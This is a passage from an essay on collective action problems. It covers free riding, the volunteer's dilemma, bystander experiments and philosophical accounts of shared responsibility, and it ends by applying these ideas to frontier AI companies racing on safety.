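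Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In that form it is too strong. Fehr and Gächter's players put some of their tokens in the common pot even when nobody could punish them. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, point to Wikipedia's unpaid writers and the 9.2 million Americans who give blood each year. Olson accepted that strong feeling could bring people together for a while, but he doubted that it could sustain many large unions.

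### Who pays the guard

Five herders who graze as they please have animals worth 2,000 in total, but could have animals worth up to 3,600. A guard who limited grazing to reach that higher total would bring each herder another 320. If he costs 500 a season, the herders gain 1,100 between them by hiring him, but none of them will pay 500 alone to gain 320. The guard is a public good, because he protects the grass for herders who haven't paid him as well as for those who have.

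The rules and penalties that would stop free riding give people something new to free ride on, which is called the second-order problem. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes a sanctioning system as "itself a common good which can be exploited". Törbel partly avoided this problem by letting the official who counted the cows keep half of each fine, which gave the official a selective incentive to monitor.

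The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested another solution in 1986. In his experiments, players in a public goods game could pay into a punishment fund, which financed a fine on whoever had given least to the public good. Players did pay into it, and contributions to the public good rose markedly. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam, 2014) cites these experiments as early work on the question.

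People who hold back from the public good may still pay for its enforcement, probably because a small sum in the fund can change what everyone else gives, while the same sum in the common pot buys only that much more of the good. A player could still leave the fund to others, but had less to gain by doing so.

A contract can also help. Suppose the guard starts work only if at least two herders sign up to pay him. If two sign, each pays 250 and gains 320. If either withdraws, there is no guard, so both do better by staying. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl showed in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that self-interested players can set up a sanctioning institution in equilibrium, even one that covers only some of them. The players in their experiment did set up such institutions. But the herders still have to settle which two will sign, and each would rather be one of the three who get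 320 without paying.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The simplest case is one in which a single person can fix the problem. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a group in which everyone gains *b* if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of commuters who drive past a broken traffic light. Any of them could get it repaired with one phone call.

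In the prisoner's dilemma, taking is best whatever the other player does. Here a driver does best to call if nobody else will, and otherwise to drive on. For each driver, there is an equilibrium in which that driver alone calls. But drivers who can't talk to each other have no way to pick one of these, and if nothing sets them apart, they may all reason in the same way. That leaves an equilibrium in which each of the *n* drivers does nothing with the same probability, *q*.

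Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who does nothing gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people also do nothing, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If one choice were better than the other, everyone would make it, so in this equilibrium the two must be equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>).

This simplifies to *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*, so the chance that a given person does nothing is

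*q* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*n*−1)</sup>.

The chance that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or

*q*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

If acting costs a quarter of what it brings each person, the results are as follows.

| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
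| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

As expected, each person acts less often in a larger group. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a hundred people are less likely than two to get the call made. Each person is willing to choose at random whether to call only if the probability that all the *others* fail to call is exactly *c*/*b*, here 25 per cent, whatever the size of the group. For nobody to call, this person must also do nothing, which is almost certain in a large group. The chance that nobody calls therefore rises towards 25 per cent as the group grows.

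On average each person gets *b* − *c*, the same as if they had made the call themselves, so the group gains nothing from having many people who could call.

In experiments, the first of these predictions holds up better than the second. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people make a single decision in groups of different sizes. Everyone in a group got 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. Among groups of three, 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher one. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the two groups of about a hundred, roughly a fifth of the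 players volunteered, although one volunteer would have been enough and the equilibrium prediction was fewer than one in a hundred.

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that people's choices are partly random. In a large group, even a little randomness makes it likely that someone will act. If each of a hundred people has a 3 per cent chance of acting, for whatever reason, the chance that nobody does is only about 5 per cent. Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave a 10-dollar bonus to all but one member of each group, and let those who received it volunteer to share theirs with the person who didn't. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the helper would get public credit, although someone else might have paid if they had waited.

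A few such people can get a traffic light repaired, but they can't save a fishery, because that requires most of the boats to limit their catch. Bergstrom and colleagues make the same exception for tasks that need widespread participation.

People who can see whether anyone has acted yet still face a dilemma. They have to decide how long to wait, as Weesie (1994) points out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. In one experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could pay for a benefit to all. Someone paid in about 84 per cent of the groups, and in two-thirds of those the payment came at the very last moment. If the problem were a leak or a fire, much of the damage could happen during that delay.

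### The seizure and the street

Much of the interest in this question goes back to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the killing and done nothing. Later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but by then the story had prompted a famous experiment.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student heard another participant stammer, choke and call for help, apparently having a seizure. The voice was a recording, as were the voices of any other participants. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening but had no way to find out what those people were doing.

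| Others the student thought were listening | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to respond | Chance of at least one report from a real group this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the time ran out.

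The last column uses a formula that Darley and Latané gave for real groups of one, two or five listeners who decide independently. By the time the voice stopped, the victim's chances of getting help would have been about the same whatever the group's size, but help would have come sooner with one listener than with five. After 45 seconds, the chance of help was about 50 per cent with one listener and zero with five.

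In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. In 91 per cent of these conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. With each additional bystander, the odds that someone would step in rose by about 10 per cent.

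The two results are compatible because one concerns how each person behaves and the other whether anyone helps. On average, 16 bystanders were present at each street conflict and fewer than four stepped in, so most people left it to others, but the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether the same people would have acted sooner if they had been alone.

The situations also differed. People in the street could generally see one another, and someone who pulled an attacker away might expect others to join in. Weesie and Franzen showed that people should volunteer more readily if volunteers share the burden. The 91 per cent figure may also overstate how often strangers help, because the researchers counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including people who knew them, and counted a calming gesture as stepping in. But the footage had no sound,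 so they missed anyone who only shouted or called the police.

### Naming someone

In the summer of 1972, a researcher left a radio unattended on a blanket on a New York beach, and a colleague stole it. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'*, one in five of the people nearby intervened if the owner had not spoken to them, compared with 95 per cent if he had asked them to watch his things. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, reports that people who had agreed to watch were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. He got a similar result with a suitcase in city cafeterias.

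In the volunteer's dilemma, appointing someone selects one of the equilibria in which a single person acts. If all the commuters know that Ann reports broken lights, the others drive on, and Ann knows that the light will stay broken unless she calls. She gets *b* − *c* if she calls and nothing if she doesn't, so she calls without needing a fine or a reward. On the beach, the promise itself probably also mattered, since people don't like to break their word.

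Everyone has to know about the appointment and know that the others know. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Kyle Thomas and colleagues had more than 2,000 people play market traders in groups of two or five. Whether players helped depended partly on the size of the group and partly on what they knew about the others' knowledge of the problem.

When one person is plainly the best placed to fix a problem, that can be enough to settle who does it. Suppose a repair is worth 10 to each of two neighbours and would cost one of them 1 and the other 5. Both can see who ought to do it. If they ignore this and leave things to chance, then in equilibrium the neighbour with the higher cost acts more often, nine times in ten compared with half the time for the other. This is because each one's chance of acting has to be just high enough to make the other indifferent between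 acting and waiting, and someone whose cost is only 1 would consider waiting only if the other was very likely to act. Real people seem to be more sensible. In an experiment by Healy and Pate that Kopányi-Peuker cites, people with higher costs volunteered less.

However, the advantage has to matter for the task. Some of Darley and Latané's students thought the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards, and they reported the seizure as readily as the rest. This version had only five students, so it is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because they only had to walk down the corridor and tell somebody.

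Naming one person also makes it clear whom the others will blame if nothing happens, but it doesn't make the job worth doing at a loss. A herder who stood guard for the season at a cost of 500 would gain only 320 from the better grazing. His neighbours would have to pay him at least 180 to cover the loss, and each would prefer that the others paid.

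## Who is responsible for a harm that no one caused alone

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a village that lives off a small lake. The fish replace themselves as long as everyone keeps to a fixed catch. If several dozen people each take one extra fish, the fish population crashes and the whole village suffers. Yet each of them can point out that it would have crashed even if they had not taken their extra fish.

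The question of who is responsible for the crash can mean who is to blame or who now has to restock the lake, and the answers can differ. A hatchery owner who has never fished there deserves no blame, but she may be the only person with fish to put back. Causing a harm is also different from being able to prevent it. A villager who took one extra fish helped cause the crash, but throwing that fish back wouldn't have prevented it.

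### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson nonetheless thinks people give up on individual responsibility too soon. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he applies two ordinary tests. A person is responsible for an outcome if she helped cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance is no excuse when she should have known. An oil executive who rewards crews for finishing a well quickly can't foresee which precaution they will skip, but she should know that they will probably skip one.

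People often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. If this excuses an official who signs a bad order, it also excuses the colleague who would have signed it in her place, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, supposing that nothing else had been enough to produce that result.

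Even so, he thinks blaming individuals can't account for all of the harm. Investigators of an oil spill might identify every careless engineer and manager, and their combined faults would still seem small beside the damage. The lake is similar, because each villager is guilty only of taking a fish, even though together they destroyed the fishery.

### The Sunday drive

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that in some cases no individual is at fault. *It's Not My Fault* (2005) is about driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He wants governments to act on climate change, but he examines the moral principles that might make the drive wrong and concludes that none of them is defensible.

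The obvious argument against a Sunday drive is that it is wrong to cause harm. But climate change will happen with or without the drive, and the drive would not cause it alone. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that this isn't enough to clear the driver. He imagines five people pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. If a sixth person joins in, her push is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is still part of the cause of the passenger's death. He thinks her push counts as a cause because she intends harm and because pushing cars off cliffs is unusual. Neither reason applies to the Sunday driver, who means no harm and is doing what millions of others do.

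It is odd, though, that a harmful act should become more innocent as more people do it. The drive does add some carbon dioxide to the air, so its effect may be tiny rather than zero. In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. If the harm is spread evenly over those emissions, a 25-mile drive causes very roughly six hours of serious harm to one person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston have since denied that the harm can be divided this way, arguing that dangerous warming emerges only from emissions as a whole.

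Sinnott-Armstrong accepts in *It's Not My Fault* that saving fuel is morally better and that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. He also suggests, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Joakim Sandberg, enjoying the Sunday drive while working for a law against it.

### A small chance of a large harm

Derek Parfit thought an act could be wrong even if nobody could notice its effect. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each turns a dial on his victim's machine a thousand times, and the victim ends up in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

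The torturers are surely still guilty. In 1984 Parfit explained this by saying that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He rejected the simpler idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of the total. Kagan gives an example against equal shares in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems right to stay and help, even when she could have gone elsewhere and saved someone who will now die.

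Four years later, Parfit gave up his own explanation too. In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine," and argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Kagan's argument also relies on single acts. He is defending consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right or wrong, and his main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a shop orders another hundred chickens each time it has sold a hundred. Most purchases then make no difference, but every hundredth one leads to a hundred more chickens living and dying in misery. A customer who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a one in a hundred chance of triggering the order, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is

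1/100 × 100 = 1 chicken's suffering.

The size of the order doesn't matter. If the shop orders 25 chickens at a time, the chance is one in 25 and the harm is 25 chickens, so the expected harm is again one chicken.

Kagan adds that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of a hundred. If 267 people buy a chicken that day, the shop orders two hundred more, and it would have done so without any one of them. Even the person who made the two-hundredth purchase made no difference, because the next customer would have taken her place. But if exactly 300 people buy one, every customer made a difference, since any of them could have kept the order down to two hundred by not buying. For a customer with no special information, the chance that the total is an exact multiple of a hundred is still one in a hundred.

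In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) argues that customers do have special information. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one purchase could lead to 5,000 extra shirts. Kagan's calculation would hold if the chance of this were one in 5,000, but Richard's sales never come near the threshold. If the chance is one in a billion, a purchase adds 0.000005 of a shirt on average.

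Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this. Shops and wholesalers throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. He argues that the slack needn't be large as long as it is reliably there.

In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Yoaav Isaacs, Adam Lerner and Jeffrey Sanford Russell reply by citing a market-wide estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because extra demand raises the price, and some other customers then buy less. If those million purchases are added one at a time, their expected effects have to sum to about 760,000, so they can't all be close to zero. Some purchases may have almost no effect, such as one by a shop employee who knows when the next order goes out. But an ordinary customer has no reason to think that her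 purchase matters far less than the others, so she should estimate its effect at about 0.76 of a chicken.

I think this is the better argument for ordinary shopping, because if slack absorbed every small change, it would also have to absorb large ones, which it doesn't.

The lake is different because it has a single threshold, so more depends on what the villagers know. Taking one extra fish carries almost no risk if they know that fish are plentiful, but it may carry a serious risk if a survey has found the stock close to collapse.

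### Helping without making the difference

Kagan's sum needs a threshold, and he argues that the torturers' dials must have one even though they don't seem to. If someone asks a victim after each turn of the dial whether he is in pain, the victim answers "no" at the start and "yes" after a thousand turns. His answer therefore changes at some point, and the turn just before that change must have made a difference he could feel.

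Julia Nefsky isn't persuaded by Kagan's argument. The line between pain and no pain may be vague, like the line between bald and not bald. If so, someone could change their answer about whether they are in pain without feeling any different. Mattias Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Kagan's argument has serious gaps but argues that the best theories of vagueness still imply a threshold.

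Nefsky's own solution doesn't need one. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) she uses another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men in a desert are painfully thirsty, and ten thousand people at its edge have a pint of water each. The people with water can pour it into a cart, which will carry it into the desert to be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop more, which he won't notice.

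Nefsky thinks a person who adds her pint can help to relieve the men's thirst even if her pint doesn't change the outcome. In a short essay for the series *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she writes that many people vote to help their candidate win, without supposing that one ballot will decide the result.

Not every contribution helps, however. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out Nefsky's conditions for an act to help bring about an outcome. It must be possible for the outcome to fail to occur partly because too few people act, and possible for it to occur partly because enough of them do. Asker imagines passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. If infallible pumps will start just before it is too late, the ship is safe whatever the passengers do, so bailing out a bucketful of water doesn't help, even if the passengers finish bailing before the pumps start.

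Nefsky agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive isn't wrong. But she thinks people have a loose duty to avoid driving and flying enough of the time, so we can judge whether they have done their part only from their choices over a longer period.

Asker objects that the reason to help may be as weak as the one Nefsky criticizes in Kagan. If laws and new technology will probably decide how much the climate warms, one person's restraint has only a small chance of making a small contribution, so a little convenience could outweigh the reason for it. This objection seems right, though Nefsky's view still has an advantage over Kagan's in cases that have no threshold.

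Other philosophers look for reasons that don't depend on results. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally do their part in a joint project share in what it achieves. Nefsky replies that adding a pint counts as doing one's part only if the pint is of some use. If it counted merely because it expressed concern for the thirsty men, holding up a banner would count too.

### Crowds and committees

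Perhaps the villagers as a group are responsible for the harm to the lake, whether or not each of them is individually responsible. But it is strange to blame a group that has never met or decided anything. Virginia Held discussed this problem in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, a building collapses and traps a man, who is bleeding. Three strangers could reach him by moving the beams together, but they can't agree on how to do it, and he dies.

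Held blames the strangers for failing to settle on some way of deciding, because any reasonable person could see that they had to organize. She doesn't blame them for failing to choose the best plan, since it may not have been obvious which one that was. On this view, people who share a lake can be at fault for never calling a meeting, even if no single catch was wrong. The argument is weaker for large groups, which find it much harder to organize.

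Organized groups are easier to hold responsible because they can make decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's decision can differ from what every member thinks. Suppose a fishing cooperative has three members and will open a spawning ground if a majority accepts each of three conditions. If each member rejects a different condition, each condition still passes two to one, and the cooperative opens the ground even though no member thinks all three conditions are met.

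| | The stock is healthy | The nets will spare young fish | Members need the money | Should the ground open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Carl** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Cooperative** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cooperative opens the ground although all three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the evidence about the options and controls what it does. The cooperative meets these conditions. If the fish then die out, each member can say that they voted honestly and opposed the result.

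Pettit calls this a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible and none of its members are. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think people reach such conclusions too quickly. They count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. Each condition in the cooperative's vote passed by two to one, so any member could have kept the ground closed by changing one "yes" to "no". All three members therefore helped cause the opening.

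Whether the three voters deserve blame depends on whether they should have voted differently. If Ana called the stock healthy without reading the survey, she should have voted differently. If all three studied the evidence and made reasonable mistakes, nobody may be to blame. More often, responsibility is divided. One person is at fault for misreading the survey and another for choosing the wrong nets, but nobody is at fault for the whole loss.

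Blaming the cooperative instead may be unfair to its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how anyone can hold a group responsible for harm that only a few members caused without being unjust to the rest. Thompson thinks we can fine an organization without settling whether it is a moral agent, but he points out that its members bear the consequences. If the cooperative were fined, the money would come from three people who all opposed opening the ground.

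### The people who can change the structure

Many harms happen without any group deciding to cause them. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Sandy can't afford to live closer to work, so she buys a car to commute. She finally finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she has spent her savings on the car. She and her children may become homeless, though nobody she dealt with has broken a law or treated her especially badly.

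Young doesn't think blame is much use here. She reserves it for people whose wrongdoing can be traced to them. For harms like Sandy's, she proposes a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions help keep an unjust system going shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together.

People who share responsibility for a harm don't all have to do the same things. Young gives four grounds for deciding who should do what, and often illustrates them with clothes made in sweatshops. One is power, which a large retailer has over its suppliers and a single shopper doesn't. Another is privilege, since people who benefit from cheap clothes can usually afford to pay more. The third is interest. Garment workers have the most to gain from change and know best what needs changing, so Young gives them a share of the responsibility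 too. The last is collective ability, which people have when they can act through an existing organization. Students, for instance, have pressed their universities to stop buying sports clothes from factories that mistreat workers.

These grounds can point to different people, because those with the most power are often content with things as they are. They also don't settle how much anyone should do. Martha Nussbaum adds another objection in her foreword to the book: if someone has a duty to work for change and ignores it for ten years, it is hard to see why nobody should blame them for those ten years. This is convincing, and it means that Young's forward-looking responsibility turns into ordinary blame as time passes.

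Thompson proposes that organizations appoint particular people to watch for faults in their structure and to correct them or recommend changes. These people need to know the organization well but be independent of it, which is difficult because people often learn how a place works from friends inside it. If they neglect the job and disaster follows, everyone will know whom to blame, however many people were involved.

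Thompson also thinks that repairing a structure requires examining some past mistakes. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of names would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the politics but regrets the choice, because investigators have to identify individual errors before they can tell which failures came from the structure.

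### When others don't do their part

Suppose ten households depend on a lake and have to raise 1,000 to repair its dam. A fair share is 100 each, but four households refuse to pay. If the other six have to cover the missing 400, they owe about 167 each. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that they still owe only 100 each. He sees the duty to do good as a shared project, in which one person's refusal shouldn't increase what the others owe.

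Murphy's limit protects people from very heavy demands. Without it, if most rich people give nothing to the poor, those who do give might have to part with almost everything they own. But the limit looks wrong in an emergency. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults nearby walks away, few people would say that the other may pull out one child and then leave because she has done her half.

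Anja Karnein defends a duty to take up the slack in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). The second child needs help just as much after the first adult has left. The rescuer has a complaint against the man who walked away, but she can't fairly refuse to help the child because of it.

Paying only a fair share toward the dam can also achieve nothing. If 600 buys no repair at all, six households that pay their share and stop have wasted their money. They should either cover the rest or agree to pay only if the full sum comes in.

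On an ungoverned pasture, a herder can do little to make up for the others' overgrazing. If one of the five herders cuts back to her fair share, the others add animals and undo most of the reduction. Even if she sells her whole herd, the other four expand from 20 animals to 24 each, and the total falls only from 100 to 96. She has given up all her income and removed a tenth of the excess over the best total of 60.

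Baylor Johnson argued in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) that people have no duty to cut back their use of a shared resource alone, but do have a duty to work for an agreement that binds everyone. Marion Hourdequin replied that someone who campaigns for limits should live by them as a matter of integrity, and that her example may persuade others. There is also a practical case for restraint when the damage could become permanent before an agreement is ready.

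Campaigning for an institution is open to the same doubt as skipping a Sunday drive, since one campaigner rarely decides whether a law passes. Kagan's method offers a way to assess this. A guard who kept the herd at 60 would bring the five herders a total of 1,100 after his pay. If a herder can raise the chance of hiring him by 10 percentage points by talking to her neighbours for an evening, her effort is worth 110 to the group. If she can raise the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, her effort is worth about 1, and she could reasonably stay at home. A herder who chairs the village council is more likely to make a difference than a newcomer, which is a good reason to expect more of him.

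## The case that AI developers face the same problem

Some economists and philosophers, and many people who build AI systems, think that competing AI companies are in much the same position as the herders. Here the users are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The resource they share is safety from a disaster that would hit everyone, such as people losing control of a powerful AI system. A developer "takes too much" when it makes its models more capable faster than anyone learns to make them safe, or when it skips tests and precautions to save time. It keeps the customers and prestige that come from being ahead, while the extra risk also falls on its rivals and everyone else.

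### What the developers share

Safety from disaster is a public good, but AI developers can still deplete it, as factories deplete clean air. Breathing doesn't use up clean air, but the atmosphere can absorb only so much smoke before people fall ill, and that capacity is a common-pool resource. The amount of risk people will tolerate can be one too. If they would accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster a year from the whole industry, a developer that adds half a percentage point leaves only half a point for all the others.

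Public trust and time to prepare are more like a fish stock. A serious accident at one company could turn customers and governments against all of them, however careful the others had been. If one developer makes dangerous models arrive six months sooner, everyone has six months less to prepare.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets supply too little safety because a company pays the whole cost of its precautions but captures only part of the benefit. They distinguish safety from the things that produce it. Safety research needs computing power, money and skilled people, which are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them from others. The findings tend to spread and are useful to everybody. Some findings also make models more capable, so a country may keep them secret even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

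They also apply Olson's idea of a privileged group. A great power may have enough at stake to pay for safety standards by itself, though acting alone could also speed up the race. International statements differ on what the public good is. In September 2024, a group of scientists meeting in Venice applied the idea of a public good to safety protocols and ways of verifying them, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month applied it to scientific understanding of AI.

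Collective action problems also differ in whether the outcome depends on one actor or on many (de Neufville, 2021, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*). A fishery can usually survive one greedy boat, but one careless developer might be enough to cause an AI disaster, so the others could lose everything despite their own restraint. In safety research, by contrast, a single lab's discovery may protect everyone.

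The comparison became popular in 2023, when thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The philosopher Tim Juvshik replied in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* that good intentions would not be enough. If some companies paused, he wrote, the others could use the time to get ahead while still benefiting from the safer development the pause made possible.

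### One company's sums

A company's interests can differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose, for illustration, that speeding up is worth 10 to a company but adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which the company would lose 100 and everyone together would lose 100,000. The company's expected loss is 1 per cent of 100, or 1, so its expected net gain is 9. The expected loss to everyone together is 1 per cent of 100,000, or 1,000. A disaster ten times as bad for the rest of the world wouldn't change the company's calculation, because the company can't lose more than it has.

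The herders bore the whole loss on the pasture between them, but here nearly all of it falls on outsiders, so the companies may have no problem to solve among themselves. If five such companies all speed up, each gains 10 and faces roughly a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. Although this harms the public, each company is on average about 5 better off than if they had all held back.

Either of two changes would put the companies in a prisoner's dilemma. The first is a bigger loss to the companies themselves. If each of them lost 300 in the disaster, a company would gain 7 by speeding up alone, but all five would be about 5 worse off if they all did it. The second is a reward taken from rivals. Suppose each company's 10 comes from customers it wins from the other four. When all five speed up, none of them wins any customers and all face the added danger, yet any one of them would still gain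 about 9 by speeding up.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that work on safety is often hard to separate from work on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident. But it finds signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks, including reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

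### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of an AI development race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest finishes first. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

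Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. However, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

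*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more teams or when they dislike each other more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because cutting corners then does little to make up for a lack of skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill and when every team's skill is public. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

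| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When skills are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so a close race is especially dangerous. Adding more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

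All the danger in this model comes from wanting to win, because a team that doesn't mind who finishes first gains nothing by cutting corners on safety. The model also has only one race, in which each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can react to what their rivals do.

### What would help companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and a big enough disaster would cost more than any company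 could pay.

They listed five things that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly:

- It trusts the others to do the same.
- It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
- It gains little by being careless while the others are careful.
- It loses a lot if everyone is careless.

In the stag hunt between the two households, holding back was the better choice only if the chance that the other household would also hold back was above two-thirds. That threshold falls to a half if the payoff for joint restraint rises from 4 to 5, the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 1, the payoff for taking alone falls from 3 to 2, or the payoff when both take falls from 2 to 1. Companies therefore need less trust in each other to hold back if someone can change any one of these payoffs in the same direction.

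The argument made by Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, assumes a clear advantage in being first, but they noted that latecomers can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research. They described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios and called it an open question whether AI development would turn out to be a collective action problem.

Much of the industry's early response consisted of voluntary principles. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) cites a survey that found 84 such documents and uses a model to examine when people would follow such principles. In the model, people belong to groups, and each person gives up something to follow a guideline. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in that group may lose part of what they have.

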